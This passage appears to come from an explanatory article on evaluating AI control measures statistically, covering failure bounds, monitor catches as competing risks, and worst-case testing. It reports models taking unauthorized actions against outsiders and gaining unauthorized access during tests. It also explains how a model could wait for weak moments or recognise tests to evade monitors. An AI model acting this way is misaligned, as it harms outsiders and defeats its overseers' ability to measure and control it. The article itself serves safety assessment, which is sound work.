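Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of the usual length, but weak prior evidence can make it longer than the rule of three requires. The initial confidence must come from something other than the failure-free runs, or the assessor counts them twice. One failure would refute the claim that the safeguard never fails, and the assessor would have to start again.

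A system's design can supply some of this confidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes a system's true failure probability, which will probably remain unknown, from the probability that an assessor can justify. The approach pairs a complex component with one simple enough that it could be free of flaws. For example, an agent might attempt harm in at most one run in 1,000, and the simple component that blocks such attempts might have at most a 1% chance of containing any flaw. If these two estimates are independent, the probability of harm in a given run is at most one in 100,000.

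The figure for the agent might be wrong, because the agent might attempt harm more often in use than in tests. But even if it attempted harm in every run, the chance that the block ever let harm through would still be at most 1%. After models took unauthorized actions against outsiders during its tests in July 2026, AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly.

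### When a run can end in harm or in a catch

In a control evaluation, a run can also end because a monitor catches the model before it causes harm. The catch is a competing event because the model can no longer cause harm in that run.

Suppose that at each step, a model trying to cause harm has a 9% chance of being caught and a 1% chance of causing harm undetected. If each run continues until one of these happens, harm comes first in 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of runs.

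Treating catches as censoring gives a very different answer. The Kaplan–Meier method removes caught runs from the risk set, and harm occurs in 1% of the remaining runs at every step. The estimated chance of harm by step 100 is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Cumulative incidence is the probability that a particular event has happened by time t, given that other events can happen first. For harm it is

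F(t) = S(0) × h(1) + S(1) × h(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h(t)

Here h is the hazard of undetected harm, and S is the probability that neither harm nor a catch has happened yet. In the example, S falls by 10% at each step, so F(t) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

| Step | Harm so far | Caught so far | Still running | Harm if catches count as censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 58.6% | 34.9% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 79.1% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
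| 50 | 9.9% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 90.0% | under 0.01% | 63.4% |

Cumulative incidence is the share of runs that end in harm when the monitor is working and every catch ends the run. The 63% figure is an estimate of the share of runs that would cause harm within 100 steps if nobody stopped them. It assumes the caught runs would have been as likely to cause harm later as the others. If the monitor mostly catches the runs that are closest to causing harm, the censoring is informative and the true figure is higher.

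The 63% figure also applies if the developer responds to each catch by immediately starting the same model on a new run. Each step still has a 1% chance of harm, so the chance that at least one run causes harm within 100 total steps is 63%. The 10% figure applies only if the developer ends the deployment after the first catch or fixes the problem before continuing.

The harm hazard alone can also hide the effect of a worse monitor. If the chance of a catch falls from 9% to 4% per step and the chance of harm stays at 1%, harm comes first in 20% of runs instead of 10%. The harm hazard is the same with both monitors, so a Cox regression that treated catches as censoring would give a hazard ratio of 1.

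When a test records no harm, the analyst must distinguish the risk per run from the risk per step. If the monitor catches the model in all of 300 runs, which last ten steps on average, the 95% upper bound on undetected harm is 1% per run or 0.1% per step. Quoting the per-step bound for a whole run would understate the possible risk tenfold.

### When the model can choose its moment

In Butler and Finelli's analysis, failures depend on which inputs a program happens to receive. A flight computer cannot behave better during a test, but a model that tries to cause harm might choose when to act, in which case its hazard is not fixed. The hazard could be zero throughout a test and high as soon as the model has a better opportunity, and no number of clean runs before then would reveal the change. Butler and Finelli note that even an ordinary failure probability requires more testing if it varies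 over time, because the analyst has to estimate it separately for each time of interest.

When a model attempts a harmful action can affect its chance of success more than the average strength of the safeguards does. Suppose the action would go undetected 1% of the time in 99 out of 100 situations, and 50% of the time in the remaining one. A test with randomly timed attempts would measure a success rate of about 1.5%, but a model that could recognize the weak situation and wait for it would succeed half the time.

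A model may also recognize that it is being tested. If it recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, only 300,000 of three million clean runs are evidence about its behavior in use. The upper bound on its failure rate in use then rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the tester doesn't know what share of tests the model recognizes, the clean runs provide no bound on that rate.

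*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated scenarios modeled on AISI's July incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and its newer Opus 5.5 in none. The paper could not determine whether the newer model was better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

Monitors can miss harmful runs. If a monitor detects half of them, the upper bound after n apparently clean runs doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse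 severity.

The failure rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The smaller set was security tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. The larger set included many other kinds of work, and a first filter flagged only 9.2 million of its transcripts for closer review. A failure rate should count only runs in which the failure was possible, so one in 120 million greatly understates the risk for a model with internet access.

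A failure-free record applies only to the model version that was tested. In the scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used, the share of runs with an attempted attack was 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. (Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated, so its rate may not carry over to real systems.) Pooling the three models' runs would give an average that described none of them. A developer who wants to apply one version's record to the next needs separate evidence that the update did not change the relevant behavior.

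Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses in its *Risk Report* (2026). The limitations listed for its August assessment include models recognizing tests more often than the company believes, sudden changes as models grow, and harmful tendencies that appear only in certain contexts. Each would leave a clean test record intact but make it less informative about later use.

### Searching for the worst case

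Testers can avoid predicting when a model will act by estimating how much harm it could cause if it acted at the most favorable moment and used its full ability. They search for the strongest behavior they can get from the model and the situations where the safeguards are weakest, instead of sampling typical runs. In the example with 100 situations, they would try to find the one where half of harmful actions go undetected, and report that 50% rate instead of the 1.5% average.

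A worst-case result can account for strategic timing, because a model that chooses when to misbehave can't cause a worse outcome than the worst case. But this holds only if testers have found the worst case or something close to it. The rule of three can't show that they have, because a search is not a random sample of the situations the model will encounter. If the search finds nothing, its result is censored at the amount of effort the testers put in, as with an expert's unsuccessful attempt to find a jailbreak.

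Searches can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose testers make ten attempts in each of 100 situations, and the true rate at which harmful actions go undetected is 10% in every situation. There is a 72% chance that at least one situation will show a rate of 40% or more by luck. Testers should use the search only to select a situation, then estimate its rate from new attempts. With 300 new attempts and no undetected harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for that situation and that way of acting.

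Even an accurate worst-case rate does not predict how often harm will occur, because a model with no tendency to cause harm may never use the weak situation. A developer who prepares for the worst case may therefore spend heavily on safeguards that are never needed. The worst-case rate is most useful when the harm would be irreversible and the developer has little evidence about the model's intentions.

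Testers can apply the same approach to a model's capabilities. If even the model's best performance falls short of what a harmful plan would require, the developer does not need to know whether it would try. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that the 38 tasks could not provide the bound. Based on all the available evidence, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

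In METR's October review of Anthropic's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also relied mainly on limits to what the models could do, rather than on safeguards or alignment training, when they concluded that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Evaluators need new evidence to make this argument for each stronger model, and by June METR had run out of tasks hard enough to provide it.
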